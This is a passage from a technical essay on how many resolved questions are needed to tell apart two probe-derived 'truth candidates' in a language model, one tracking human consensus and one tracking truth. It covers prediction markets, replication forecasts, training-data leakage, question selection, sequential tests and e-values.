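Markets can also disagree with one another, so there isn't always a single human consensus forecast. *Prediction Markets?*, a study of more than 2,500 markets in the 2024 US election campaign, found different prices for identical contracts on different exchanges. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt favored the outcome that occurred, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These figures don't rank the exchanges, which offered different sets of contracts, but they show that the error rate on political questions can be several times higher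 on one set than on another.

Specialists may differ from the market too. In June 2026, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported that Polymarket gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record, while the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gave it 28%. If A matched the specialist, B matched the market, and they always differed by this much, a significance test would need about 1,750 questions to tell them apart. So the tester has to decide whose consensus B is meant to report before looking for its errors.

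### Predicting experiments

People are wrong more often about the results of experiments. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, which pairs the summary of a recent neuroscience study with a version that gives a plausible but altered result. Human experts picked the real version 63.4% of the time, and those who rated themselves most knowledgeable about the item reached only 66.2%. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%.

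Item difficulty also correlated only weakly between the models and the experts (0.15), compared with an average of 0.75 between one model and another. If the models' errors were fully independent of the experts', a model and an expert would give opposite answers on about 416 items in 1,000, and the model would be right on 72% of those. A significance test would then need about 95 items for 80% power.

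That compares a model with one expert at a time, but a consensus is usually more accurate than its members. If experts erred independently, the majority of five would be right 74% of the time. The model would then be right in only 61% of the disagreements, and the test would need about 490 items. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so the number needed is probably between the single-expert figure and 490.

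A consensus candidate may also resemble the model more than it resembles real experts. It is the model's representation of what people would say, so it leaves out any human mistakes the model hasn't learned about. The high correlation between models suggests that two features learned from the same text could share many errors, which would leave fewer discordant questions than a comparison with real people would.

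Human experts may know things that the model doesn't. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined human and model answers to 100 BrainBench items, using models only slightly better than the experts. The models always did better with a person added than alone. In terms of the mixture weight w, the model's share was below 1, which raises the number of questions needed to tell the two candidates apart.

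A high human error rate is not enough if the models are wrong as often. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested experts and models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20% correctly and the models 14% to 26%, so the best model was only about six percentage points ahead of the experts. Many questions required a number or a written answer, so an 80% error rate doesn't mean that experts would get 80% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

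The experts were also good at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever their confidence. A consensus candidate that was as cautious as the experts would rarely be confidently wrong, so most of A's gains would have to come from questions where people said they were unsure. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and stronger ones may show a clearer advantage.

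Training can create an advantage that the original model lacked. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two AI research ideas will work better. The system, which combined a specially trained GPT-4.1 with a search of past papers, was right on 64.4% of the pairs about language processing, well ahead of 25 human experts. Standard models such as o3 did no better than guessing on the full set, even with the same search. A tester who probed one of these standard models might find no belief about the ideas more accurate than the human consensus.

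### Predicting replications

Replications, in which researchers repeat a published study on new data, are closer to the test needed for truth candidates, because people state probabilities beforehand and the outcome is a yes or a no. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled 103 findings from four projects in psychology, economics and social science. Prediction markets among researchers correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate in 73% of cases, ranging from 61% to 86% across projects.

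Part of the error was systematic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Lowering every price by this difference would have improved the Brier score by 0.017 without any knowledge of the individual studies, which is about as large as the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) also found that markets were too optimistic in a sample of 70 studies.

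A larger program gave similar error rates. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated. Human forecasts collected by two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time, using the accuracy measure that gave each method its highest score.

It is less clear that models predict replications better than people do. None of the three automated methods in the same program predicted them consistently. In the first round of the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition that began in 2025, no entry beat a Brier score of 0.25, though nearly all did in the second. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the 41 health research claims in the third round replicated about ten percentage points less often than the earlier claims, and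 the entries may have relied too much on the earlier rate. A model whose advantage comes from using the overall replication rate may therefore lose it on the next set of studies.

### Mathematics

Mathematical statements are already true or false, with no element of chance, so a candidate with enough knowledge could improve on the consensus by its entire Brier score.

Experts can be wrong about statements they have relied on for decades. The 3SUM hypothesis held that no algorithm could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps as n grows. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was a similar claim, with n³, about finding the shortest routes between all n points in a network. Computer scientists had used both hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted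 both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof.

Estimating an error rate would require a list of open statements, chosen before anyone knew which would be refuted, with a probability from experts for each. Two refutations are not enough, and these two are not independent surprises, because the same paper refuted both hypotheses.

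The proof also doesn't show that the model doubted the hypotheses beforehand. It may have shared the experts' view until it worked through the argument. In that case, a probe that read its activations on the statement alone could have found the same mistaken answer in both candidates, and the refutation would not have helped choose between them.

### Discordant questions and waiting times

Suppose A corrects one in five of the consensus's errors and is right on 80% of discordant questions. There is then one discordant question for every four consensus errors. At that success rate, a sign test needs 20 discordant questions to reach 80% power.

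| Questions | People wrong, per 1,000 | Discordant, per 1,000 | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench markets | 90–130 | 22–32 | 620–890 |
| Election-eve markets, by exchange | 70–330 | 18–83 | 240–1,140 |
| Replication markets, 103 findings | 270 | 68 | 300 |
| Replication forecasts, later program | 220–240 | 55–60 | 330–360 |
| BrainBench, single expert | 366 | 92 | 220 |
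| BrainBench, majority of five | 260 | 65 | 310 |
| Conjectures given 95%, if calibrated | 50 | 12 | 1,600 |

The one-in-five figure is a guess, loosely based on the 17% that superforecasters cut from the market's score. If A corrected one error in ten and still won 80% of the disagreements, every number in the last column would double. It may take fewer questions to tell apart candidates that give probabilities.

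By March 2026, Polymarket had resolved 591,187 markets, but 52% were about sports and 35% about cryptocurrency. Only 24,297 concerned politics and 3,656 technology. The Kalshi markets in *TimeSeek* lasted between 2 and 337 days, with a median of 89, so a tester who asked about them when they opened would have had half the answers within three months. Other questions can take far longer. Of the 90 market questions that ForecastBench gave to human forecasters in July 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later. A tester who needs 750 answers by a certain date should therefore start with many more questions than that.

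Replications are slow and scarce. The larger program began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026, and all these projects together have produced only a few hundred outcomes. A new test would need most of the outcomes produced in a decade, and the older results may already be in models' training data.

New experimental results are a better source. Journals publish them continuously, so the tester can immediately use studies that appeared after the model's training data ended. But turning results into good questions is expensive. The 405 questions in *SciPredict* cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about $830 and 18 hours each. At that price, 300 questions would cost about $250,000.

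## Choosing questions without tilting the comparison

Resolving a question takes time and often money, but once a tester has trained a probe, getting the candidates' answers to a new question takes only a quick run of the model. The tester can therefore collect answers to thousands of questions and resolve only those on which the candidates disagree most. This can reduce the number of questions to resolve a hundredfold, and it is fair to both candidates as long as the choice depends on their answers and not on the outcomes.

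### Waiting only for disputed questions

Suppose the two candidates' probabilities differ by 0.5 on 1% of questions and are identical on the rest. The root mean square disagreement is √(0.01 × 0.25), or 0.05. With the largest possible variance, the sample-size formula gives about 3,100 questions for a significance test with 80% power. The candidates disagree on only about 31 of these, and the tester needs to resolve only those, because the answers to the others can't help tell the candidates apart.

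If the tester instead resolved 31 questions at random, there would be a 73% chance that none of them was disputed.

Real disagreements vary in size, so skipping questions usually loses a little information. In the earlier 1,000-question example, waiting for only the 20 large disagreements to resolve would reduce the expected lead from 3.2 to 3.0 standard errors if A is right, and from 2.1 to 1.8 if B is right.

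The simplest way to rank questions is by δ, the size of the disagreement. If the tester plans to use the log score, a better ranking uses the average weight of evidence a question would provide, giving equal chances to A and B being right:

½(q − q′)(logit(q) − logit(q′))

Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.02 nats, while forecasts of 0.99 and 0.89 give 0.125 nats, about six times as much for the same gap δ. Ranking questions by this measure favors forecasts near 0 and 1, so the tester should do it only after recalibrating both candidates and limiting extreme probabilities.

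*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the same idea in its method, DivDis, to choose between classifiers that fit their training data equally well. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. Its label for a picture of a cow on sand would show which it had learned.

1. Train several classifiers on the same labeled examples, while pushing their predictions on a second, unlabeled set to be statistically independent of one another.
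2. Rank the unlabeled examples by the total distance between the classifiers' predictions.
3. Get labels for the examples at the top of the list, and keep the classifier that gets the most of them right.

The experiments usually compared two classifiers using 16 labels, which was enough to find the better one. In one task, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and a single label was enough. Labeling examples at random was much less efficient, because the classifiers agreed on many of them.

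Truth candidates will usually need more than 16 resolved questions. This is because DivDis trains its classifiers to disagree, and because a photograph's label involves no luck, whereas a good forecast can score worse than a bad one on any single event. Random labeling does have the advantage that the choice of examples doesn't depend on the classifiers. If the tester later finds a third truth candidate, questions chosen because A and B disagreed may do little to separate it from either of them.

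### Why disagreement helps

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a future version of their benchmark could score an AI agent only on markets where it meaningfully disagrees with the crowd. The suggestion is sound because, if the agent gives the true chances, doubling the disagreement δ quadruples its expected lead but only doubles the standard error of its average lead. One of the reasons they give, that the standard error shrinks when the agent's forecasts are far from the market's, is mistaken. By their own variance formula, the standard error grows in proportion to the disagreement.

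This depends on the agent being about as reliable on disputed questions as on others. It may well be less reliable there, because large disagreements include the cases where one forecaster has made a large mistake. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was less reliable on near-certain markets in *TimeSeek*. Suppose the disagreement doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the mixture weight w falls from 1, its value for an agent that gives the true chances, to 0.75. The expected lead then only doubles, and so does the standard error, so the test still needs about 785 questions. The tester should therefore plan for a lower w on disputed questions than on the whole pool.

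### Selecting by outcome

Waiting for the outcomes and scoring only the surprises would favor whichever candidate gives less probability to what usually happens, even if it is the worse forecaster. Choosing questions this way may seem natural because a consensus candidate can only score worse than its rival where people were wrong.

Suppose the consensus gives each of 1,000 events a probability of 0.9 and is calibrated, so 900 of them happen. Another candidate gives each event a probability of 0.7. The table shows both candidates' average Brier scores.

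| Forecast | All 1,000 questions | The 900 events that happened | The 100 that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Other candidate, 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The consensus is the better forecaster, but it loses badly on the 100 surprises. A candidate that gave every event a probability of zero would get a perfect score on those 100 questions.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a forecaster could know and a larger part that was pure chance. A perfect forecaster gave the correct distribution for each outcome, while an "extremist" gave the same distribution shifted upward by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster had an average log score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist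 appeared to be better, scoring 1.88 against the perfect forecaster's 2.30.

Even a proper scoring rule like the log score stops being proper when the weight given to a question depends on its outcome. Lerch and colleagues point out that choosing cases by the forecasts doesn't cause this problem. A tester can therefore fairly select the questions with the largest disagreements, or those on which the consensus was above 0.9, but must then count every selected question, however it resolves.

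Keeping too many surprises has a similar but milder effect. Suppose the tester keeps all 100 events that didn't happen and a random 100 of the 900 that did. Half of the kept events happened, so the consensus now scores 0.41 and the other candidate 0.29. The tester can correct this by giving a weight of nine to each kept event that happened, because each stands for nine in the original set. Many researchers balance their datasets to have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and would need a similar correction before comparing probabilities.

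*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that even reporting results separately for questions that resolved "yes" and "no" can mislead. In the table, the calibrated consensus probabilities look too low for the events that happened and far too high for those that did not.

Deadlines can also cause selection by outcome. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening within a year. If the tester stops after six months and scores the questions that have already resolved, all of them will be "yes", because a "no" takes the full year. A candidate that gave 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25, while one that gave the correct 0.3 would get 0.49. The tester should score a question only after its deadline, even if the answer is known earlier.

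### Using questions that have already resolved

Using questions that have already resolved saves the tester from waiting, but it can make these biases harder to see. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found the deadline problem in published datasets. One dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved that early if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had resolved by a certain date.

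A more serious danger is that the model learned the outcome in training. By the time an outcome appears in training data, informed people know it too, so a candidate's correct answer could reflect either the model's belief or what people would now say. If the tester compares that answer with an old market price, the candidate will also seem to have predicted an outcome that was already in the training data.

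*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models partial memory of an outcome as moving an honest forecast some fraction of the way toward that outcome. If the fraction is λ, the Brier score falls by a share λ(2 − λ), so moving halfway removes 75% of it. If the honest forecast was 0.9 and the event didn't happen, moving halfway changes the forecast to 0.45 and reduces the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.20. If the event did happen, the forecast moves to 0.95 and the score falls only from 0.01 to 0.0025. Leaked outcomes therefore help most on surprising outcomes, which are also where a candidate can gain most over the consensus.

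Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the models still did better on the earlier questions by enough to fail the check. Training data is more informative about events soon after the cutoff than about later ones, so accuracy can fall over time in the same way without any leakage.

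They also proved that a tester cannot use forecasts and outcomes alone to measure how much leakage has improved a score. The tester needs an outside reference, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff, or a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff. With these methods, they found only one clear sign of leakage in the leading models they tested, so old questions are not always contaminated.

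*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows how far older questions can distort a comparison. Douven asked 15 language models 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The models were up to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. On the original set of 208 questions, the average forecast of the small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of the large ones. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was only 8.9%. The ranking of the models also changed considerably.

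For truth candidates, the simplest solution is to use questions that resolved after the developer released the model. Stated cutoffs are less reliable than release dates. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, though it might have guessed. If the model's weights haven't changed since its release, a probe can answer such questions today just as it would have before they resolved. The tester still has to keep the outcomes out of the prompt and the probe's training data.

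Answers are difficult to keep out of a prompt that includes search results. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages about nearly 400 resolved questions, using date filters that should have excluded anything published after each question opened. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since their publication date, while others had links to newer stories in a sidebar. On 93 questions whose answers had leaked, a language model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most.

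Telling the model to ignore later events is not a solution. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models cannot reliably judge whether something they know dates from before or after a given day. Copies of web pages saved before the questions resolved are safer.

If the tester uses market prices to check whether a candidate follows human consensus, the date of the price also matters. On Douven's original 208 questions, the final price had a Brier score of 0.098. The price in August 2025, when the training data of the most recent models ended, scored 0.132, and the price in September 2024 scored 0.204. Comparing a model from 2024 with the final price would give people more than a year of extra news on some questions. The fairest comparison is with the price at the model's cutoff. Some markets had no trades by then, so Douven had to use their opening prices.

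### Writing questions automatically

Most teams can't write several thousand questions by hand, but language models can. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 2,500 news articles and company reports. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 draft questions, and other agents checked whether each draft was interesting, unambiguous and possible to resolve. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine. The system wrote them in less than a week, and all were due to resolve within about three months.

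If the candidates disagree on 1% of questions, two batches of this size would provide about 30 disputed questions, almost enough for the test in the first example.

Automatic resolution is less reliable than careful work by hand. Three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth joined in when they disagreed. An expert then checked 100 of the results and found four errors. Two questions had the wrong answer, and two should have been annulled because the required data wasn't available. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

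When the candidates are close, even a few wrongly recorded answers can change the result. Suppose A gives the true chance, 0.95, and B gives 0.90. If 2% of the recorded answers are reversed, the events appear to happen 93.2% of the time, and A's expected advantage falls from 0.0025 to 0.0007. If 5% are reversed, they appear to happen 90.5% of the time, and B has the better expected score.

Selecting by disagreement makes it practical to check every answer by hand. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so 31 disputed questions would take about seven hours, while 3,100 would take about 670 hours.

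Writing the questions before the events is also important. Paleka and colleagues examined questions that other researchers had generated from later news reports. News mostly covers things that happened, and the questions often contained details nobody would have asked about in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. A truth candidate could do well on these questions by recognizing what sounds like a news story.

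### What selection costs

A candidate can win on the disputed questions and still have the worse total score. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose A's 0.9 is the correct probability on the 20 questions where B gives 0.5. A then has an expected lead of 3.2 points in total Brier score on those questions. On the other 980, A gives 0.85 and B gives 0.82. If those events have a 75% chance, B is slightly closer each time, and its expected lead on them is 5.0 points, which more than offsets A's.

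Recalibrating both candidates on a broad sample makes this less likely, because it would move 0.85 and 0.82 closer to 0.75. The tester can also resolve a random tenth of the undisputed questions and count each one ten times. This gives a fair estimate for the whole pool, though it is noisier than the estimate from resolving every question. If the tester only wants to learn which candidate is right when they disagree, the disputed questions are enough.

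Disputed questions may also be unusually ambiguous. Two candidates can give very different probabilities because the wording has two readings, in which case the outcome mostly reflects which reading the resolver chose. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, the three agents that looked up the answers disagreed on 8.7% of the questions, including all five that the system annulled. But those agents were looking up answers that were already available, and nobody seems to have measured whether forecasters also disagree more about flawed questions.

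Even a weak tendency of this kind would matter. If 3.9% of 3,100 questions are flawed, that is about 120 questions. If the candidates disagree sharply on a quarter of those, the disputed questions will include about 30 flawed ones alongside the 31 useful ones, so about half of them will be useless.

Someone who hasn't seen the candidates' answers should reread every selected question before it resolves and remove any that are unclear. The person who later looks up the outcomes shouldn't see the answers either. Otherwise, they could throw out a question because its outcome favors the candidate they want to lose.

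## Deciding as answers arrive, and among many candidates

Questions resolve one at a time, often over months, and the result may be clear long before the last answer arrives. Stopping early can halve the average number of questions needed, but the tester needs a rule designed for it. Repeating an ordinary significance test until it gives a significant result produces far too many false winners.

### Checking an ordinary test too often

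Suppose two candidates are equally good, and the tester runs a test at the 5% level after every 100 questions, up to 1,000. Each check has a 5% chance of finding a difference by luck. The checks overlap, so these chances don't simply add up, but each additional check raises the chance of finding a false difference at least once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives this overall chance.

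| Number of checks | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A tester who keeps checking the results without limit will eventually find a false winner, and this problem also affects forecast comparisons. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally accurate forecasters over 600 questions. A one-sided test at the 5% level declared a winner 12% of the time when the tester could stop after 150, 300 or 450 questions as well as at the end.

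Pocock's solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. Five checks at the 1.58% level, or ten at the 1.06% level, give an overall false-positive rate of 5%. In a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, 31 of 59 patients responded to one and 23 of 67 to the other by the last of five planned checks. The difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.58% level, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

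Because of the stricter level, the tester must be ready to resolve more questions. For candidates that differ by 0.1 near even odds, a single test with 80% power takes 785 questions, while a plan with five checks takes up to about 965. Such a plan suits questions that resolve in a few large batches, such as at the end of each month.

### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945) introduced the *sequential probability ratio test* in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It lets the tester check after every question whether the evidence is strong enough to choose between the two candidates.

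1. Before any answers arrive, recalibrate both candidates, limit their extreme probabilities, and choose an acceptable chance of error, α.
2. When a question resolves, calculate the weight of evidence for A.
3. Add it to a running total.
4. Choose A if the total reaches ln((1 − α)/α), and choose B if it falls to the same number below zero. Otherwise, wait for the next answer.

For an error rate of 5%, the limits are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 nats, in either direction. That corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

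Suppose A gives every event a probability of 0.9 and B gives every event 0.8, as in the example of the bill. Each "yes" adds 0.118 to the total and each "no" subtracts 0.693. The test would choose A after 25 "yes" answers in a row, or B after 5 "no" answers in a row. With a more typical mixture, 61 "yes" answers and 6 "no" answers bring the total to 3.03, which is enough to choose A.

The average length of the test is the average final total divided by the average weight of evidence per question. If A is right, the total finishes near +2.94 about 95% of the time and near −2.94 about 5% of the time, so it averages 2.65. Each question adds 0.037 on average, so the test takes about 72 questions. If B is right, each question adds an average of 0.044 in B's favor, and the test takes about 60. The last answer usually carries the total a little past the limit, which raises these averages to about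 75 and 65. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 130 questions.

This reduction is typical. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) prove in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that when the two error rates are equal, the sequential test reduces the average number of observations by between 36% and 75%. Their proof uses a continuous version of the problem, in which evidence arrives in very small amounts. The reduction is 51% at error rates of 5% and 58% at 1%. It can almost disappear when the error rates are very small and differ greatly from each other.

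The saving holds only on average. At 5% error rates, roughly one test in ten takes longer than the fixed-size test would have, so the tester still needs extra questions in reserve.

According to *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024), Wald's approximate limits do not provably keep both error rates below their targets, but a more conservative pair does. For 5% errors, the conservative limits are plus and minus ln(20), or 3.00 nats, so the guarantee requires very little extra evidence.

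Adding up the evidence also assumes that the questions are independent, so the tester should use one question per event or a method that accounts for correlation between questions.

### When neither candidate gives the true chances

The error rates also assume that one of the candidates gives the true probabilities, but probably neither is exactly right. The next table shows approximately how the test behaves in other cases, for the same pair of forecasts and with limits of 2.94 nats.

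| True chance of "yes" | Chance of choosing A (0.9) | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | over 99% | 40 |
| 0.90 | 96% | 75 |
| 0.87 | 74% | 110 |
| 0.85 | 45% | 115 |
| 0.80 | 5% | 65 |
| 0.70 | under 1% | 25 |

When the true chance lies outside the range between the two forecasts, the test quickly picks the closer candidate. This is a sensible choice, but it doesn't show that the chosen candidate is accurate. If the true chance is 0.70, the test picks B after about 25 questions, even though B's forecast is off by 0.10.

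The test is least reliable when the true chance lies between the two forecasts. If the true chance is 0.87, A is off by 0.03 and B by 0.07, but the test picks B about a quarter of the time, well above the 5% error rate it was designed for. If the true chance is 0.85, the forecasts are equally far off, but the test still picks one of them.

*Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020) gives an example where the sequential test also loses its speed advantage. The test has to decide whether a coin lands heads 80% or 20% of the time, with an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. When one of these rates is correct, it needs only about a third as many flips as a fixed-size test. When the coin is actually fair, the result is meaningless because both verdicts are equally likely, and the test needs about four more flips on average than the fixed-size test. About 5% of these runs take more than 65 flips.

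Fauß and Poor point out that the sequential test gives little warning of this because it always ends close to one of its limits, whereas a fixed-size test can end with a narrow or a wide margin. The only clue is an unusually long run. Wald's remedy was to set a maximum number of observations. For example, if the total hasn't reached either limit after 200 questions, a tester could stop and report that the candidates are too close to separate.

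The sequential test is therefore a good way to choose between two recalibrated candidates. It is less suitable for showing that one is more accurate than the other, because that claim shouldn't depend on either being exactly right.

### E-values

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Large values are therefore unlikely when the hypothesis is true. For example, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%.

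E-values are often explained as bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis on one question after another, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable if the hypothesis were true. The gambler's money is the e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore check after every question and stop whenever they like.

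The sequential probability ratio test uses the probability A gave to all the outcomes so far, divided by the probability B gave to them. This ratio is an e-value against the hypothesis that B's probabilities are true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that if A's probabilities are true, the logarithm of this ratio grows faster on average than that of any other e-value against that hypothesis. But rejecting the hypothesis that B is exactly right doesn't show that A is better.

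Henzi and Ziegel constructed an e-value against the hypothesis that B's Brier score is at least as good as A's. It relies on the fact that A has the better expected Brier score when the true chance is on A's side of the midpoint between the forecasts. Let m be the midpoint and g the tester's guess at the true chance, which must also be on A's side. After each question, the tester multiplies the e-value by

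g/m if the answer is "yes", or (1 − g)/(1 − m) if it is "no"

If the true chance is exactly m, the expected multiplier is g + (1 − g), which equals 1. If the true chance is on B's side of m, the expected multiplier is below 1. The e-value can therefore grow steadily only if A is better.

If candidate A forecasts 0.9 and candidate B forecasts 0.8, the midpoint is 0.85. When the tester guesses 0.9, each "yes" multiplies the e-value by 1.06 and each "no" multiplies it by 0.67. Because either candidate could be better, the tester runs a second e-value with the roles reversed and requires one of them to reach 40 instead of 20. If A is right, its e-value takes about 340 questions on average to reach 40.

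That is far more than the 75 questions of the sequential probability ratio test, mainly because the e-value has to rule out a true chance of 0.85, which is harder than just choosing between 0.9 and 0.8, as the ratio test does. A fixed-size significance test of the Brier difference takes 283 questions for 80% power. The e-value takes about 480 for the same power, so being able to stop at any time raises the number by about 70% in this example.

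A poor guess g weakens the test but can't make it invalid. If the true chance is 0.87, A is still the better candidate, but an e-value based on a guess of 0.9 tends to shrink. A guess of 0.875, halfway between the midpoint and A's forecast, would let it grow slowly. But if A is exactly right, that guess raises the average number of questions needed from 340 to 470. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, where the true chance lay between the two forecasts, guesses like this worked nearly as well as knowing the true chance, and clearly better than using the better forecaster's own probability.

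In their simulations, ordinary tests also generally had more power than e-values when the tester didn't stop early. In a study of rain forecasts for four airports, the two approaches mostly led to the same conclusions. In one comparison of forecasting methods, the e-value passed 10 after 9% of the data at one airport, 27% at another and 85% at a third.

A rain forecast for five days ahead is made before the outcomes for the next four days are known. Henzi and Ziegel handled this by splitting the forecasts into separate series and averaging their e-values, which reduced the power. Truth candidates can raise a similar problem, because they may answer every question before any of them resolves. Multiplying the results is still safe if the questions are independent, but not if one outcome changes the chance of another.

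### Better on average, or only sometimes

Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that B is at least as good as A on every question, so rejecting it shows only that A was better on some of them. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. With enough data, a good test would reject the hypothesis that the rival is always at least as good, even though the rival is the better forecaster overall.

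The rain study had a similar result. For next-day forecasts in Brussels, two versions of a method had average Brier scores of 0.117 and 0.118. An ordinary test of the average difference was not significant (p = 0.07), but the e-value was about 130. For truth candidates, a result like this would suggest that A sometimes contains information that B lacks, but it wouldn't be enough to choose A.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* therefore provides e-values for the average difference, along with a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of intervals, one after each question. With a 95% sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to that point. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. Once an interval excludes zero, the tester can stop and name the candidate that has done better so far.

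The method works even if neither forecaster is right and the difference between them changes over time, though its main version requires scores with a fixed range, such as the Brier score. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, the better forecaster changed several times. The chance that an ordinary 95% interval had missed the true average difference at least once rose well above 5%, while the paper's main confidence sequence never missed it.

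By the formula for the simplest version, a 95% confidence sequence is at least 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval with the same variance. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many questions.

A confidence sequence can still detect a very small difference if there is enough data. The paper compared forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds for 25,165 baseball games. The odds' Brier score was better by 0.0006 to 0.0027, with an e-value of 2,979.

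An early conclusion may not hold as more questions resolve. In the paper's analysis of the Brussels rain forecasts, one method was ahead by 2012, lost its clear lead from late 2012 to late 2015, and regained it in 2016. If A's advantage changes over time, the tester could stop when it is unusually large. The conclusion should therefore cover only the questions resolved so far.

### Correcting for many candidates

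Burns thought that even 1,024 candidates would probably make little difference. If one of them gives the true chances, any of the other 1,023 could still score better by luck.

The tester can keep a total log score for each candidate and stop when one has a large enough lead over all the others. With a single rival, a lead of 3.00 nats, or odds of 20 to 1, keeps the chance of a wrong choice below 5%. With 1,023 rivals, the tester can require odds of 20 × 1,023, or 20,460 to 1. The chance that any particular rival ever gets that far ahead of the true candidate is at most 1 in 20,460, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%. The required lead is ln(20,460), or 9.93 nats, only 3.3 times the lead needed with a single rival.

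The increase is small because evidence from independent questions multiplies, so each doubling of the number of candidates raises the required lead by 0.69 nats. At 0.037 nats per question, as in the bill example, that takes about 19 more questions.

The same correction works for a significance test, where the tester divides the 5% level by the number of rivals. Of the more than 500,000 possible pairs among 1,024 candidates, only the 1,023 that include the best candidate matter, because a wrong candidate can win only by beating the best one. The table shows the number of questions needed for 80% power against a rival that differs by 0.1 near even odds.

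| Rivals | Bits needed to choose | Required lead in log score | Questions for a significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 nats | 785 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.94 nats | 1,250 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 9.93 nats | 2,400 |
| 1,048,575 | 20 | 16.86 nats | 4,000 |

The number of questions triples when the number of rivals goes from one to 1,023, but quadruples when the disagreement with the closest rival is halved. A single rival that differs by 0.05 therefore takes more questions (3,140) than 1,023 rivals that each differ by 0.1.

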